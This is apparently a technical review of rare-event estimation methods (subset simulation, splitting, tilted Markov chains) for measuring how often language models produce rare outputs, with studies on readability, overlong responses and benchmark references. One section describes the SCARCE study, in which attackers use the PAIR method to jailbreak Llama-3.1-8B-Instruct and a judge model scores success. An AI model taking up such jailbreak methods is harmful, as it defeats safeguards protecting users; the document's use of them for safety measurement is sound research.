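Helal and Elvira (2025), in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, tested a version of subset simulation that draws new samples from a single adjusted distribution instead of running Markov chains. Their example had two inputs, three failure regions and a failure probability of about $3.5 \times 10^{-3}$. The relative error was 84% with 50 samples per round and 73% with 200. Ordinary sampling error would have halved with four times as many samples, so the method was probably missing whole regions.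 Their own method adjusts several distributions at once, and with four distributions and 200 samples per round its error was about 16%. The comparison shows that extra samples help little when they all fall in the same region, but it does not measure how fast a Markov chain mixes.

In these examples, the algorithm has trouble moving between regions it has already found. A misleading score can prevent it from finding a region at all. *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (Breitung, 2017) argues that the method depends on assumptions about the structure of the failure region that are not immediately obvious. A later version of the paper is subtitled "Counterexamples".

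For example, let failure mean that the first input exceeds 4, which has probability $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$, or that the second exceeds 5, which has probability $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$. Suppose the score rises steadily with the second input but does not depend on the first until the first passes 3.9. The early levels then select samples with a high second input, and nearly all of them have an ordinary first input. Most runs would reach failure only through the second input and give an estimate of about $3 \times 10^{-7}$, roughly a hundredth of the true value.

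A toxicity classifier could cause the same problem. If its score rises with every swear word but rises for a threat only once the threat is complete, successive levels will contain stories with more and more swearing, even if most stories above the final threshold contain threats.

### A test on short stories

The most detailed evidence on how suffix resampling mixes comes from Dorman and colleagues. They used TinyStories-8M, a smaller relative of the model in the Weighted Ensemble experiments, and generated completions of 100 tokens from the prompt about a rhinoceros. They studied two scores. One is the completion's log-probability. The other is the automated readability index, which estimates the age a reader needs to be to understand a text:

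$$\text{ARI} = 4.71\,\frac{\text{characters}}{\text{words}} + 0.5\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 21.43.$$

An index value of 1 corresponds to a child of five or six, and 14 to a university student. High values are rare for a model trained on children's stories, and Dorman and colleagues treat them as an example of unwanted behaviour. They capped the index at 15 because a few texts with extreme values had made the chains reject nearly all other texts.

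Like Wu and Hilton's chains, theirs use a smooth tilt instead of hard levels. The target is

$$p_\lambda(x) \propto P(x)\,e^{-\lambda\phi(x)},$$

where $\phi$ is the score. A negative $\lambda$ favours high scores and a positive one favours low scores. After rewriting an ending, the program accepts a text with score $\phi'$ in place of one with score $\phi$ with probability $\min(1, e^{-\lambda(\phi'-\phi)})$.

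Each chain went through ten values of $\lambda$, from the weakest tilt to the strongest, and started each one from the text it had reached under the previous one. One set of chains moved towards high scores and another towards low scores. Each chain made 40,000 steps per tilt. There were 400,000 samples for each tilt, which implies ten parallel chains.

The program then discarded the first 10% of each chain's samples at every tilt. It also used the Gelman–Rubin statistic to compare the parallel chains. This statistic is close to 1 when the chains' averages differ little compared with the variation within each chain. If it was 1.1 or more, the program discarded all the samples for that tilt. About 7 million of the 8 million readability samples remained. Discarding the first 10% accounts for most of the loss, so probably no more than two or three of the 20 tilts failed the test.

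To recover probabilities under the original model, the program gives every remaining sample the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{1}{\sum_j \alpha_j\, e^{-\lambda_j \phi(x)}/Z(\lambda_j)},$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the share of samples that came from tilt $j$ and $Z(\lambda_j)$ is the average of $e^{-\lambda_j\phi}$ under the original model. These averages are unknown, so the program solves for all of them together from the same samples. This works only if neighbouring tilts produce overlapping scores. Dorman and colleagues also added 200,000 ordinary completions, for which $\lambda = 0$.

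For comparison, they drew 4.2 million completions directly. That took about 420 million tokens for each score, roughly as many as the chains used, since a rewritten ending has 50 tokens on average. The tilted samples reached scores whose estimated probabilities were orders of magnitude below those that direct sampling could detect. In the tails, they also gave much narrower confidence intervals relative to the estimates.

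This is good evidence that suffix resampling can find rare text efficiently. It is weaker evidence that the probabilities are right, because direct sampling had few or no hits in the tails to check them against. The intervals are rough because they come from resampling about ten whole chains in each direction.

Dorman and colleagues provide the best available check on mixing. They compared the final estimates with those from the first half of each chain's steps. Most changed little, but some tail estimates changed by nearly as much as their final value, so the first half had given either almost zero or almost twice that value. They conclude that the tail estimates probably have the right order of magnitude but could still change substantially. They recommend longer chains over more chains, because only longer chains reduce the error that remains from the starting point.

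The chains mixed worst under strong tilts towards high readability scores. They often got stuck in repetitive text, such as a story in which the syllable "ru" repeats more than 50 times in a row. The model gives such text a fairly high probability once the repetition has begun, and its long "words" raise the score. Almost any other ending lowers the score so much that the program rejects it.

Early tokens also rarely changed. Of the 40,000 steps at one tilt, only about 400 proposed rewriting a completion from its second token onwards, and a strongly tilted chain would reject almost all of those proposals.

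In an appendix, Dorman and colleagues repeated the analysis with four other prompts and half as many steps per tilt. The tilted samples reached further into the tails than direct samples did, except at the low end for one prompt, where the researchers suggest a different series of tilts might work better.

### From tilts to hard levels

These results do not transfer directly to subset simulation, because a tilt and a level reject different proposals. If $\lambda = -1$ and a stuck story has the maximum index of 15, the program accepts less than 1% of proposed endings that lower the index to 10. With a hard level at 9, it would accept all of them, because every text above the level counts equally. A chain is therefore less likely to get stuck on one extreme text under a level than under a strong tilt.

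The tilted chain has the advantage that it can pass through lower-scoring texts. If two kinds of story are connected only through lower-scoring ones, a tilted chain can sometimes cross between them by small changes, while a chain restricted to scores above a level has to make the whole change in one step.

Standard subset simulation also makes far fewer moves: nine from each seed, compared with 40,000 per tilt in this experiment. This is partly because it starts with 100 seeds that already follow approximately the right distribution, whereas a tilted chain has to adapt to each new tilt. Nine moves may still be too few for text, since some estimates in this experiment kept changing after 20,000. Running subset simulation with the same model, prompt and readability index would show how many moves it needs, and would take little compute because TinyStories-8M is small.

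### Networks and logical formulas

Splitting has been used for longer on other discrete objects. Papaioannou and colleagues note that mathematicians have studied subset simulation under the name "generalized splitting", and one of its uses is to count the solutions of a logical formula. The formula has $n$ true-or-false variables and consists of clauses that must all hold. If a random assignment satisfies it with probability $p$, there are $2^n p$ solutions. The score is the number of clauses that hold. The simplest move flips one variable and keeps the change if the score stays at or above the level.

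This move is local. Flipping a variable affects only the clauses that contain it. All assignments are equally likely, so the flip does not make the rest of the assignment improbable, as replacing a word in a sentence can. The chains can still fail to mix when the solutions are far apart.

Suppose ten variables are arranged in a ring, with clauses that require each variable to be true if the one before it is. The only solutions are all true and all false. When the level allows one broken clause, 92 assignments qualify, namely the two solutions and the 90 assignments with a single unbroken block of true variables. A chain can get from all false to all true by growing the block, which takes 276 steps on average. At the final level it can't, because flipping any one variable breaks a clause. As in the two-route example, the population has to contain both solutions already when it reaches the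 last level.

How fast a chain mixes depends on the problem. Mathematicians have proved that a chain of local changes used to count the matchings in a network (sets of links that share no endpoint) mixes in time polynomial in the network's size. A similar guarantee for all logical formulas is very unlikely, because even deciding whether a formula has a solution is NP-complete, and most computer scientists believe that no efficient method exists for such problems. A trained language model has no simple structure to base such a proof on, so anyone who uses these moves on text has to measure the mixing.

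Tied scores also occur in engineering studies of networks. In *An adaptive subset simulation algorithm for system reliability analysis*, Chan, Papaioannou and Straub consider networks whose components have only a few possible states, such as working or failed. The resulting ties can cause substantial errors in the standard algorithm, so their version chooses the conditional probability and the number of samples for each level as it runs. This could also help with coarse ratings of stories, but it would not help the chains change a story's opening.

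## Can the sampling be moved into a continuous space?

The sampling can be moved into a continuous space because every completion is a function of a list of random numbers. Continuous subset simulation can run on those numbers and still estimate the model's own $p$. This is difficult because a small change to the numbers either leaves the text unchanged or replaces whole tokens. Three studies from 2026 define their levels in other continuous spaces, but each estimates a probability different from $p$.

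### A completion as a function of normal numbers

To draw a token, a program can divide the interval from 0 to 1 into pieces, one for each token in the vocabulary and as long as that token's probability. It then draws a uniform random number and picks the token whose piece contains it. A standard normal number $z_t$ supplies the uniform number as $F(z_t)$, where $F$ is the normal distribution function. The pieces depend only on the prefix, so the token is a fixed function of one random number and the prefix:

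$$x_t = g(z_t,\, x_{1:t-1}).$$

Applying $g$ from the first token to the last turns the vector $z = (z_1, \dots, z_T)$ into a completion $G(z)$, and

$$p = P\big(R(G(Z)) \ge \gamma\big),$$

where $Z$ is a vector of $T$ independent standard normal numbers. This is the form that engineers use. The program can apply the continuous move, which shrinks $z$ by a factor $\rho$ and adds fresh noise, then write the text that the new numbers produce and accept it if its score clears the level. Every point in this space corresponds to a real completion. The program does have to control the random draws, so it can't use a service that draws the tokens itself.

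The problem is that $G$ is piecewise constant, with jumps between the pieces. Suppose a text has 100 tokens, each chosen independently from two equally likely options, so that only the sign of $z_t$ matters. One move changes a given sign with probability $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$.

| $\rho$ | Tokens changed on average | Chance that no token changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 12 | about 3 in a million |
| 0.99 | 4.5 | 1% |
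| 0.9995 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.9999 | 0.45 | 64% |

If tokens were independent, this would be acceptable, because $\rho$ would only control how many scattered tokens the move replaces. But in a language model, changing one token alters the pieces for every later token, so the old random numbers may map to different tokens, which alter the pieces further. At $\rho = 0.9995$, about one token changes directly, but on average half the text comes after it. If that half changes too, the move does much the same as suffix resampling, which in this space means keeping the first $c$ numbers and redrawing the rest.

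Keeping the later numbers can preserve more of the old ending, though. In the earlier story that mentions Lily six times, if the program orders the pieces from the most to the least likely token, "Lily" gets the piece from 0 to 0.5 at each later mention. If the first mention changes to "Tom" and "Tom" becomes the likeliest name with the same probability, "Tom" gets that piece instead, and the old numbers produce "Tom" throughout. This change only has to clear the level, whereas changing the first name alone would have had an acceptance probability of about $10^{-10}$. But if the new name takes two tokens instead of one, every later number applies to the wrong word, and the rest of the story will probably be different.

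The flat pieces also make the acceptance rate misleading. A proposal that leaves the text unchanged always clears the level, so it counts as accepted. If the program tunes $\rho$ for an acceptance rate of 40% at a very demanding level, $\rho$ may settle near 0.9995, where almost all the accepted moves change nothing in the text. The numbers still drift, but at $\rho = 0.9999$ their correlation with the starting values takes about 7,000 moves to fall to one half. Gradients don't help, because the score's gradient is zero everywhere except at the jumps.

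### Splitting on activations

Parulekar and Liu avoid the jumps by working with activations instead of text. After one of their models processes a prompt, its final-layer activations at the last position form a vector of 512 numbers. A normalisation step and a fixed matrix turn this vector into the logits. Their event, that a given token has the highest logit, is therefore a region of a 512-dimensional space, and their score, the logit margin, varies continuously across that space. A random prompt gives a random vector, and the chance that the vector lies in the region is exactly the probability Wu and Hilton set out to estimate.

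Nobody has a formula for how these vectors are distributed, so the method fits one and samples from that:

1. Run the model on 65,536 random prompts and store the activations.
2. Whiten them, which means shifting and transforming the vectors so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and each has mean 0 and variance 1.
3. Describe the whitened coordinates by independent Student-t distributions with five degrees of freedom. These give extreme values far more probability than a normal distribution does.
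4. Start 2,000 particles from stored vectors. Set the level at the 60th percentile of their margins, and copy the survivors until there are 2,000 again.
5. Move every particle 900 times inside the level. Repeat from the choice of level until the margin reaches zero.

With 40% of the particles surviving each time, a target of probability $10^{-5}$ takes about 13 levels and one of $10^{-9}$ about 23.

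The moves use the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm. If $u$ is a whitened vector and $\pi$ the fitted density, the proposal is

$$u' = u + h\,\nabla \log \pi(u) + \sqrt{2h}\,\xi,$$

where $\xi$ is standard normal noise and $h$ sets the step size. The program rejects $u'$ if its margin is below the level and otherwise applies the Metropolis–Hastings rule. The gradient belongs to the fitted density, so it pulls particles towards typical activations and away from strange ones. It does not point towards the target token, and only the rising levels push the particles there. In the tuning runs, moves without the gradient gave a median loss 2.1 times as high, even though the program made twice as many of them.

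These chains appear to mix well. The program adjusts $h$ during the first 126 moves so that the chains accept 57% of proposals, and the margin's autocorrelation time is 9 to 13 moves in the runs that Parulekar and Liu display. However, the autocorrelation time could be this short even if every chain had missed the same region.

### A loss that stays finite at zero

The tests use Wu and Hilton's models and prompt distributions, with equally rare target tokens. Comparing methods on such targets is awkward because the Itakura–Saito loss is infinite when an estimate is zero. Instead of relying on Wu and Hilton's correction curve, Parulekar and Liu score the raw estimates with a new loss:

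$$\ell(p, \hat p) = p^{\alpha-2}\int_p^{\hat p} \frac{t-p}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt.$$

The loss is zero only when $\hat p = p$, and a small positive $\varepsilon$ keeps it finite at $\hat p = 0$. The exponent $\alpha$ controls how heavily underestimates are penalised relative to overestimates. At $\alpha = 1.5$, an estimate ten times too low is penalised as much as one ten times too high, and larger values penalise underestimates more. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0$, the formula becomes the Itakura–Saito loss. A further setting, turned off for the results below, gives rarer targets extra weight.

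The main competing method is Wu and Hilton's quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), which recombines parts of the activations from different prompts as if the parts were independent. The table gives average losses over the eight prompt distributions.

| Model | Splitting, $\alpha=1.5$ | QLD, $\alpha=1.5$ | Metropolis–Hastings on prompts, $\alpha=1.5$ | Splitting, $\alpha=2$ | QLD, $\alpha=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
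| 1 layer | 17.3 | 67.3 | 455.9 | 670 | 7.9 |
| 2 layers | 50.8 | 53.7 | 453.0 | 20,500 | 2,017 |
| 4 layers | 27.6 | 47.0 | 380.2 | 4,547 | 857 |

Splitting also has a lower squared error in the logarithm than QLD, the other activation method, at all three sizes, but QLD has the lower Itakura–Saito loss. The ranking flips because QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, and the Itakura–Saito loss mainly penalizes underestimates. The Metropolis–Hastings sampler looks much worse here than in Wu and Hilton's own results because it often returns zero, and no correction curve is applied here to replace the zeros.

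None of these losses is small. For $\alpha = 1.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0$, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of $m$ in either direction has a loss of $2\sqrt m + 2/\sqrt m - 4$, which is 3 for a tenfold error, 16 for a hundredfold error and 59 for a thousandfold error. The best average loss in the table, 17.3, corresponds to every estimate being wrong by a factor of about 110. The typical error is probably smaller, since a few terrible estimates can dominate the average. In the two-layer model, strings of hexadecimal characters account for two thirds of splitting's loss. Without them, splitting's average loss would be about 19, compared with 52 for QLD.

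The new loss also penalizes zero estimates unevenly. With the $\varepsilon$ used for $\alpha = 1.5$, the loss for a zero estimate is 30 when the true probability is $10^{-9}$ and about 3,400 when it is $10^{-5}$, so zero estimates for a few of the more common targets can outweigh those for many of the rarer ones.

Splitting's advantage is clearest for rare targets. Parulekar and Liu group the targets by the number of hits among the $2^{32}$ reference samples. In every group with fewer than 2,000 hits (probabilities below about $5 \times 10^{-7}$), splitting had a lower symmetric loss than QLD in all three models. For targets with more hits, QLD had the lower loss in the two-layer model (14.9 against 89.2) and in the four-layer model (9.9 against 30.7).

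### The price of a fitted distribution

Apart from the first factor, which comes from stored activations, the method estimates how much probability the fitted distribution puts in the target's region. More particles and longer chains bring the estimate closer to that probability, which may differ greatly from the share of prompts that produce the token.

The estimates can depend heavily on the shape of the tails. A value above 6 has a probability of about one in a billion under a standard normal distribution and about one in a thousand under the method's Student-t distribution, which has five degrees of freedom. (The Student-t distribution is also too wide for ordinary values, because its variance is 5/3 and the whitened data have variance 1.) Parulekar and Liu tried several tail shapes on 12 targets with hexadecimal prompts in the two-layer model. With normal tails, 92% of the estimates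 were at least a thousand times too low. With Student-t tails, the share was 50% with ten degrees of freedom, 8% with five and zero with three. It was also zero with five degrees of freedom when many coordinates could be extreme at once. Tail shape made much less difference for the other two prompt distributions in this test.

Repeating the run does not reveal the problem. In five runs per target, the typical standard deviation between runs was at most 0.10 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 1.26. The errors varied between targets by 0.7 to 3.1 on the same scale. Someone estimating a single unknown probability could therefore get five closely agreeing estimates that are all wrong by a factor of a hundred.

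A particle that has moved in this space will almost never correspond exactly to a text, because a finite set of prompts can produce only a finite set of vectors. It may be close to the activations of a real prompt or far from those of any prompt. The method also can't supply an example prompt to inspect, and Parulekar and Liu advise combining its estimates with checks on real inputs.

Splitting also saves little computation on models this small. One estimate takes about $3 \times 10^{15}$ arithmetic operations, enough to run roughly eight million ordinary prompts through the two-layer model, judging by the study's count for one of Wu and Hilton's samplers. Splitting needs a new run for each target token, while direct sampling tests them all at once, so splitting for 256 targets would take about half as many operations as drawing the $2^{32}$ reference samples. Splitting should compare better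 on larger models, because each move computes only the model's final step.

### Prompts built from normal numbers

RARETRAP, the method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (September 2026), keeps real text throughout. What is random is a vector $z$ of 200 independent standard normal numbers, which a fixed map turns into a prompt of 40 tokens. The map uses the token embeddings of a surrogate model, meaning the vectors by which that model represents the tokens in its vocabulary. For position $\ell$ it computes

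$$e_\ell(z) = \mu + C^{1/2} Q R_\ell\, z$$

and picks the token whose embedding is nearest to $e_\ell(z)$. Here $\mu$ and $C$ are the mean and covariance of the embeddings, $Q$ carries the 200 numbers into the embedding space, and $R_\ell$ is an orthogonal matrix that differs between positions. The program draws $Q$ and the $R_\ell$ at random once and then keeps them fixed.

This map also has flat pieces, since all the vectors in one region give the same prompt. But each token depends directly on $z$ and not on the tokens before it, so changing one token does not change the others. However, the map does not make a sensible word order more likely, and the response may still change completely when one token of the prompt changes.

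The target model answers each prompt with its most likely token at every step. Responses are scored by either length or repetition. The length score is the number of tokens, with a final threshold of 20,000. The repetition score is $1 - D_2D_3D_4$, where $D_n$ is the share of distinct sequences among all runs of $n$ consecutive tokens. Its final threshold is 0.99. The program runs subset simulation with the settings of the worked case and Au and Beck's original moves, which accept or reject the change to each of the 200 numbers separately. If at least 20 of the first 200 prompts already show the event, the program reports the share that do and stops.

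RARETRAP estimates the share of prompts from this artificial distribution that provoke the behaviour. With Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, the estimates for overlong responses ranged from 0.0013 for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 1 for Phi-4-reasoning, which reached 20,000 tokens on all 200 prompts. The choice of surrogate affects the estimate about as much as the choice of model does. For Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, the estimate was 0.545 with the model's own embeddings and 0.0093 with those of Qwen3-0.6B. Raising the number of normal inputs from 100 to 400 also raised the estimate for Qwen3-14B from 0.00077 to 0.0055. The study therefore presents the results as comparisons under a common reference, not as rates that users would see.

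RARETRAP needs only prompts and responses, so it also works on commercial models. It estimated a probability of 0.013 for GPT-5.4 and 0.00034 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, after 1,900 and 3,700 evaluations respectively. These services sample their responses at random, so the probability is over both the prompts and the model's sampling. A safety filter blocked 73% of the ordinary prompts to Claude, so nearly all of the long responses came from the other 27%.

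The check against direct sampling covered four combinations of model, surrogate and behaviour, with five runs each. In all four, the average of the five runs fell inside the 95% confidence interval from direct sampling. The study claims accuracy only for the range of probabilities in this comparison.

Most of the events are too common for subset simulation to improve much on direct sampling. The estimate of 0.019 for Mistral-7B took 1,900 evaluations. With that many, direct sampling would have an error of about 16%, and so would subset simulation if correlation within the chains gave $\gamma = 3$ in Au and Beck's formula. For Qwen3-14B, the estimate of 0.0033 took 2,800 evaluations, and the errors would be 33% for direct sampling and 23% for subset simulation with the same $\gamma$.

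Ties are a more serious flaw, which the study acknowledges. In one run on Qwen3-14B, the first and second levels were both 275 tokens. Every particle had already cleared the second level, but the algorithm would still multiply its estimate by 0.1, making it ten times too low. (The study lists no estimate for this run.) Counting the particles that lie above each new level, as in the earlier rule for ties, would prevent this error.

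### Levels over a population of users

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, June 2026) studies how often a population of users gets a model to break its safety rules. A fraction $\eta$ of the users are attackers and the rest are harmless. The attackers use PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting a harmful request over several turns. The target is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A response counts as a jailbreak when the judge model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, gives it a probability above 0.80 of being unsafe. The data consist of 2,016 requests, about half of them harmful, each with 20 turns.

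The program builds the continuous space from the judge's last-layer vectors, averaging them over the response and compressing the resulting 4,096 numbers to 64. The simplest score, the position along the direction in which these vectors vary most, worked best. The levels follow the 10% rule. The study describes the moves only as Markov chain Monte Carlo restricted to the current level. If the moves change the 64 numbers directly, a moved particle may not match any real conversation, as with Parulekar and Liu's activations.

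The cascade of levels estimates the probability that a conversation scores above some threshold. Multiplying this estimate by precision divided by recall, both measured on labelled conversations, converts it into an estimate of the probability of a jailbreak. Precision is the share of conversations above the threshold that are jailbreaks, and recall is the share of jailbreaks that score above it.

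With this correction, the estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average, for $\eta$ between 0.001 and 0.1. But the agreement is nearly built in. Let $r$ be the share of attacks that succeed, and let $s_a$ and $s_b$ be the shares of attacks and of harmless conversations above the threshold. On the labelled attacks, precision divided by recall equals $r/s_a$. Apart from sampling noise, the corrected estimate is then

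$$\big(\eta s_a + (1-\eta)s_b\big)\frac{r}{s_a} = \eta r\left(1 + \frac{1-\eta}{\eta}\,\frac{s_b}{s_a}\right).$$

The reference value is $\eta r$. The success rate $r$ appears in both the estimate and the reference, so comparing them mainly tests whether harmless conversations pass the threshold. This would explain why the estimates match the references to within 2.6% even though the references themselves are uncertain by about 28%. These false positives matter, because at $\eta = 0.001$ a ratio $s_b/s_a$ of only 0.001 doubles the estimate. A score based on distance from the centre of the jailbreaks had an average error of 57%.

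Direct sampling could measure $r$ easily. Wang and colleagues found that 5 to 25% of the attacks succeed, and at a rate of 10% it takes about 900 attacks to measure $r$ to within 10%. The fleet's jailbreak probability is small only because the method's user chooses a small $\eta$ and multiplies by it. In a test on a second kind of attack, the estimate's accuracy depended heavily on the labels. The estimate was within 3% of its target when the correction factor was refitted to the new attacks, but 42% too low with the factor from the old attacks.

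The study also tests the method on a classifier of handwritten digits. Over 100 images, the average misclassification rate was 0.004026, measured from a million direct samples per image. With its best score, the method estimated 0.004025, while an existing version of subset simulation estimated 0.0096. However, the accurate version used about 667,000 classifier calls per image. With that many calls, direct sampling would record about 2,700 errors at the average rate.

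Wang and colleagues also prove a guarantee that holds even if the program stops early. If the estimate for each level is not too high on average, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the running estimate never exceeds $1/\delta$ times the true probability of reaching the current level. At $\delta = 0.05$, this means there is at least a 95% chance that the true probability is always at least a twentieth of the estimate. The guarantee sets no upper limit on the true probability, although they describe it as making the estimate a valid upper bound.

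## How can an estimate be checked, and at what cost?

The most direct way to check a rare-event method is to run it on a problem with a known answer. Engineers usually start with a linear failure boundary, for which a formula gives the probability. For text, exact probabilities can be computed only in small cases, and otherwise the reference has to come from a huge number of direct samples. Neither reference is available for an event too rare to sample directly from a real model, so users also need ways to spot a bad estimate from the method's own runs.

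### The linear test

Take $d$ independent standard normal inputs and let failure mean that their scaled sum reaches $\beta$:

$$\frac{z_1 + \dots + z_d}{\sqrt d} \ge \beta, \qquad p = \Phi(-\beta),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The scaled sum is itself standard normal for any $d$, so the answer is the same with two inputs or 1,000. Setting $\beta = 4.75$ gives $p \approx 10^{-6}$, and $\beta = 6.36$ gives $10^{-10}$. The correct levels are known too. For six steps of 0.1 they are 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75, so a tester can see at which level a program goes wrong.

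The test is good for finding programming mistakes and for checking how the error grows with the number of levels. It is much less useful for predicting how the method would perform on text. With 1,000 inputs, the inputs at a typical failing point average only about 0.16 above zero, so a Markov chain can reach failure through many tiny changes. The acceptance rates and step sizes that work here therefore don't carry over to token moves.

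The linear test also has a single connected failure region, and every level has the same shape as the final one. *Estimation of Failure Probabilities via Local Subset Approximations* (2020) notes that standard subset simulation assumes the intermediate regions approach the final shape continuously, which is automatically true in the linear test. However small the failure probability in the test, a good result can't show that a method would find a second failure region or work when the score is misleading.

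Breitung constructed examples in which this assumption fails. In one, an input follows a normal distribution up to 3.5 and has a much heavier tail beyond that. The early levels reflect only the normal part, so the samples move towards a less likely kind of failure. Breitung also points out that different scores can define the same failure region. A method that passes a test with one score may therefore fail with another, even though $p$ is the same.

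Engineers also use harder tests. Helal and Elvira chose four examples with no closed-form answer, some with several separate failure regions, and drew $10^{10}$ direct samples to get reference values. For the example with a failure probability of $3.48 \times 10^{-3}$, this gives about 35 million failures and a relative error of about 0.02%. Drawing this many samples is practical because the score is a short formula. Drawing the same number of 200-token completions from a language model would require generating two trillion tokens.

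### Exact answers for text

If the vocabulary and the length limit are small enough, a program can list every completion. With four tokens and ten positions, there are $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ completions. The program runs the model once on each of the 349,525 unfinished prefixes, multiplies the next-token probabilities along each path, and adds up the probabilities of the completions that show the event. It can also work backwards from the completions to compute the prefix value function $\psi$ exactly for every prefix. A tester can then compare a practical score with $\psi$, the ideal score.

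The test can also use a large model if sampling is restricted to the four most likely tokens at each step. There are then $4^{10}$, or about a million, ten-token completions, and the test can use real language and a real classifier. It would measure $p$ for this restricted sampling rule, which is enough for a test. But the number of completions grows fourfold with each token, so 15 tokens would require about a billion classifier calls.

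Dynamic programming can compute the exact probability for longer texts when the model is a Markov chain that looks only at the last token or two and a finite automaton can recognise the event. A finite automaton reads the text one token at a time and has only a few possible states. Dynamic programming combines all the texts that lead to the same state, so it doesn't have to list them.

Suppose the tokens are "a" and "b", the prompt ends in "a", and the model writes 20 tokens. The next token is "b" with probability 0.001 after "a" and 0.01 after "b". The event is that "bbb" appears somewhere. The automaton only has to remember how many "b" tokens the text currently ends with. Let $f_r(j)$ be the probability that "bbb" appears within the next $r$ tokens if the text now ends with $j$ of them and the event has not yet occurred. Then $f_0(j) = 0$ and

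$$\begin{aligned}
f_r(0) &= 0.999\,f_{r-1}(0) + 0.001\,f_{r-1}(1),\\
f_r(1) &= 0.99\,f_{r-1}(0) + 0.01\,f_{r-1}(2),\\
f_r(2) &= 0.99\,f_{r-1}(0) + 0.01.
\end{aligned}$$

The first nonzero values are $f_1(2) = 0.01$, $f_2(1) = 10^{-4}$ and $f_3(0) = 10^{-7}$. Each further token adds almost exactly $10^{-7}$ to $f_r(0)$, because the run of "b" tokens can start in one more place. After 20 rounds, $p = f_{20}(0) = 1.80 \times 10^{-6}$. This takes 60 short calculations, whereas a full list would contain about a million texts. The values $f_r(j)$ also give the exact $\psi$ for every prefix in which the event has not yet occurred.

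This case can expose a mistake. Suppose a program stops at token 10, keeps the prefixes that end in "b" or already contain "bbb", and discards the rest. The run can start in 18 places, and the program misses the eight after token 10. Its estimates would average about $1.0 \times 10^{-6}$, and nobody would have a reason to doubt them without the exact answer.

The method works for larger chains too. With a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, a model that looks only at the last token and an automaton with four states, the calculation for 20 tokens takes about 80 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in seconds. Such a chain could be fitted to real stories, but it would still be too easy a test for Markov chain moves. Replacing one token in it changes only the probabilities of that token and the next, whereas in a language model, renaming a character in the first sentence affects the probability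 of every later mention of her. The test can therefore show that a program computes the right quantity, but not that its moves would mix well on real text.

### Direct samples as a reference

For a full language model, the reference has to come from direct sampling. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (Zuev, 2015) describes direct Monte Carlo as needing too much computation for routine use in engineering, but as very robust and often used to check other methods. Since $n$ hits give a relative error of about $1/\sqrt n$, an error of 3% requires about 1,000 hits, or about a billion completions at $p = 10^{-6}$. References often rest on far fewer hits. The main result of Liu and colleagues relies on 13, and Wu and Hilton could expect only about four for their rarest tokens.

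Xun and colleagues generated a billion responses for their benchmark, PosteriorBench. They used Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small chat model, to generate 50 million responses of at most 50 tokens to each of 20 prompts from real conversations. Simple text rules check each response for seven behaviours, including swearing, Chinese characters, mentions of goblins and repeating a word three times in a row. Of the 140 combinations of prompt and behaviour, 108 have at least 500 hits, so their reference probabilities have errors below 5%. The benchmark uses 21 of these 108, with probabilities from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-1}$.

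Each hit is also an exact sample from the model's distribution given that the behaviour occurs, which is the distribution subset simulation is meant to sample from at its last level. A tester can therefore compare a method's samples with these hits to see which kinds it finds and which it misses, as well as checking its estimate of $p$.

PosteriorBench provides each method with the model and the yes-or-no rule, and requires a sampler that shows the behaviour in at least 10% of its responses. It then compares the sampler's hits with the real ones using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between two distributions' probabilities. Averaging over real hits shows what the sampler misses, while averaging over the sampler's hits shows if it produces text that the model would hardly ever write.

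No method was accurate with few inferences, where one inference is the generation or scoring of one response. The methods that needed the fewest inferences choose a system prompt or add a vector to the model's internal activations, and they stopped improving after about $10^5$ inferences. Ordinary fine-tuning on real hits matched them after about $10^6$ inferences and continued to improve. Almost none of the other training methods did better than fine-tuning with the same number of inferences, including the twist functions of Zhao and colleagues. These other methods failed mostly on the rarest tasks, where they found few hits to learn from.

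The activation method's results also show why a test needs more than one event. The method reached the 10% threshold in all 108 combinations for swearing, dashes, Chinese characters and repeated words. It never reached it for goblins, mentions of ChatGPT or phrases like "it's not X, it's Y". Both groups include common and rare events, so rarity does not explain the difference.

Xun and colleagues also used each sampler to estimate $p$ by importance sampling with 960 draws. The fine-tuned model at its largest budget, mixed with the original model, had the lowest average error, 1.2 on a natural-log scale, or a factor of about 3.3. Without the mixing, the error was 1.4, a factor of about four. Direct sampling would have been far more accurate, because fine-tuning at this budget begins with roughly three million direct draws. Even for the rarest task, these contain about 31 hits, and counting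 them gives $p$ to within about 18%. A trained sampler can still be worthwhile for someone who wants many examples of the behaviour or will use the sampler repeatedly.

PosteriorBench leaves out methods that need a graded score, so these results do not show how well splitting works. But Xun and colleagues released all the responses, so anyone can run splitting on the same tasks with a score of their own. Some of the behaviours have natural intermediate levels. A text can't repeat a word three times in a row without first repeating it twice, so "twice in a row" is a valid level that every hit must reach. The rarest of these tasks has $p = 1.80 \times 10^{-5}$, estimated from about 900 hits, so it is a much better test than the cabinet story in the Weighted Ensemble study.

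Reference estimates from direct sampling become harder to obtain as models grow. Xun and colleagues drew about a million responses from Qwen3.8-27B and ten million from Gemma-4-31B-it, all to one prompt. The rarest event they tested on Qwen3.8-27B has a probability of $1.94 \times 10^{-4}$ and occurred 193 times, so an event a hundred times rarer would have occurred about twice.

### What to count as cost

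Comparing methods by the number of completions is misleading when some of them do much more work per completion. A fairer measure is the cost of direct sampling for the same accuracy, divided by the cost of the method:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{(1-p)/p}{\delta^2}\cdot\frac{c}{C}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the relative standard deviation of one run, $C$ is the total compute used by that run, and $c$ is the compute needed to generate and judge one direct completion. If every completion takes the same compute, $C/c$ is the number of particles and the formula reduces to the one Liu and colleagues use.

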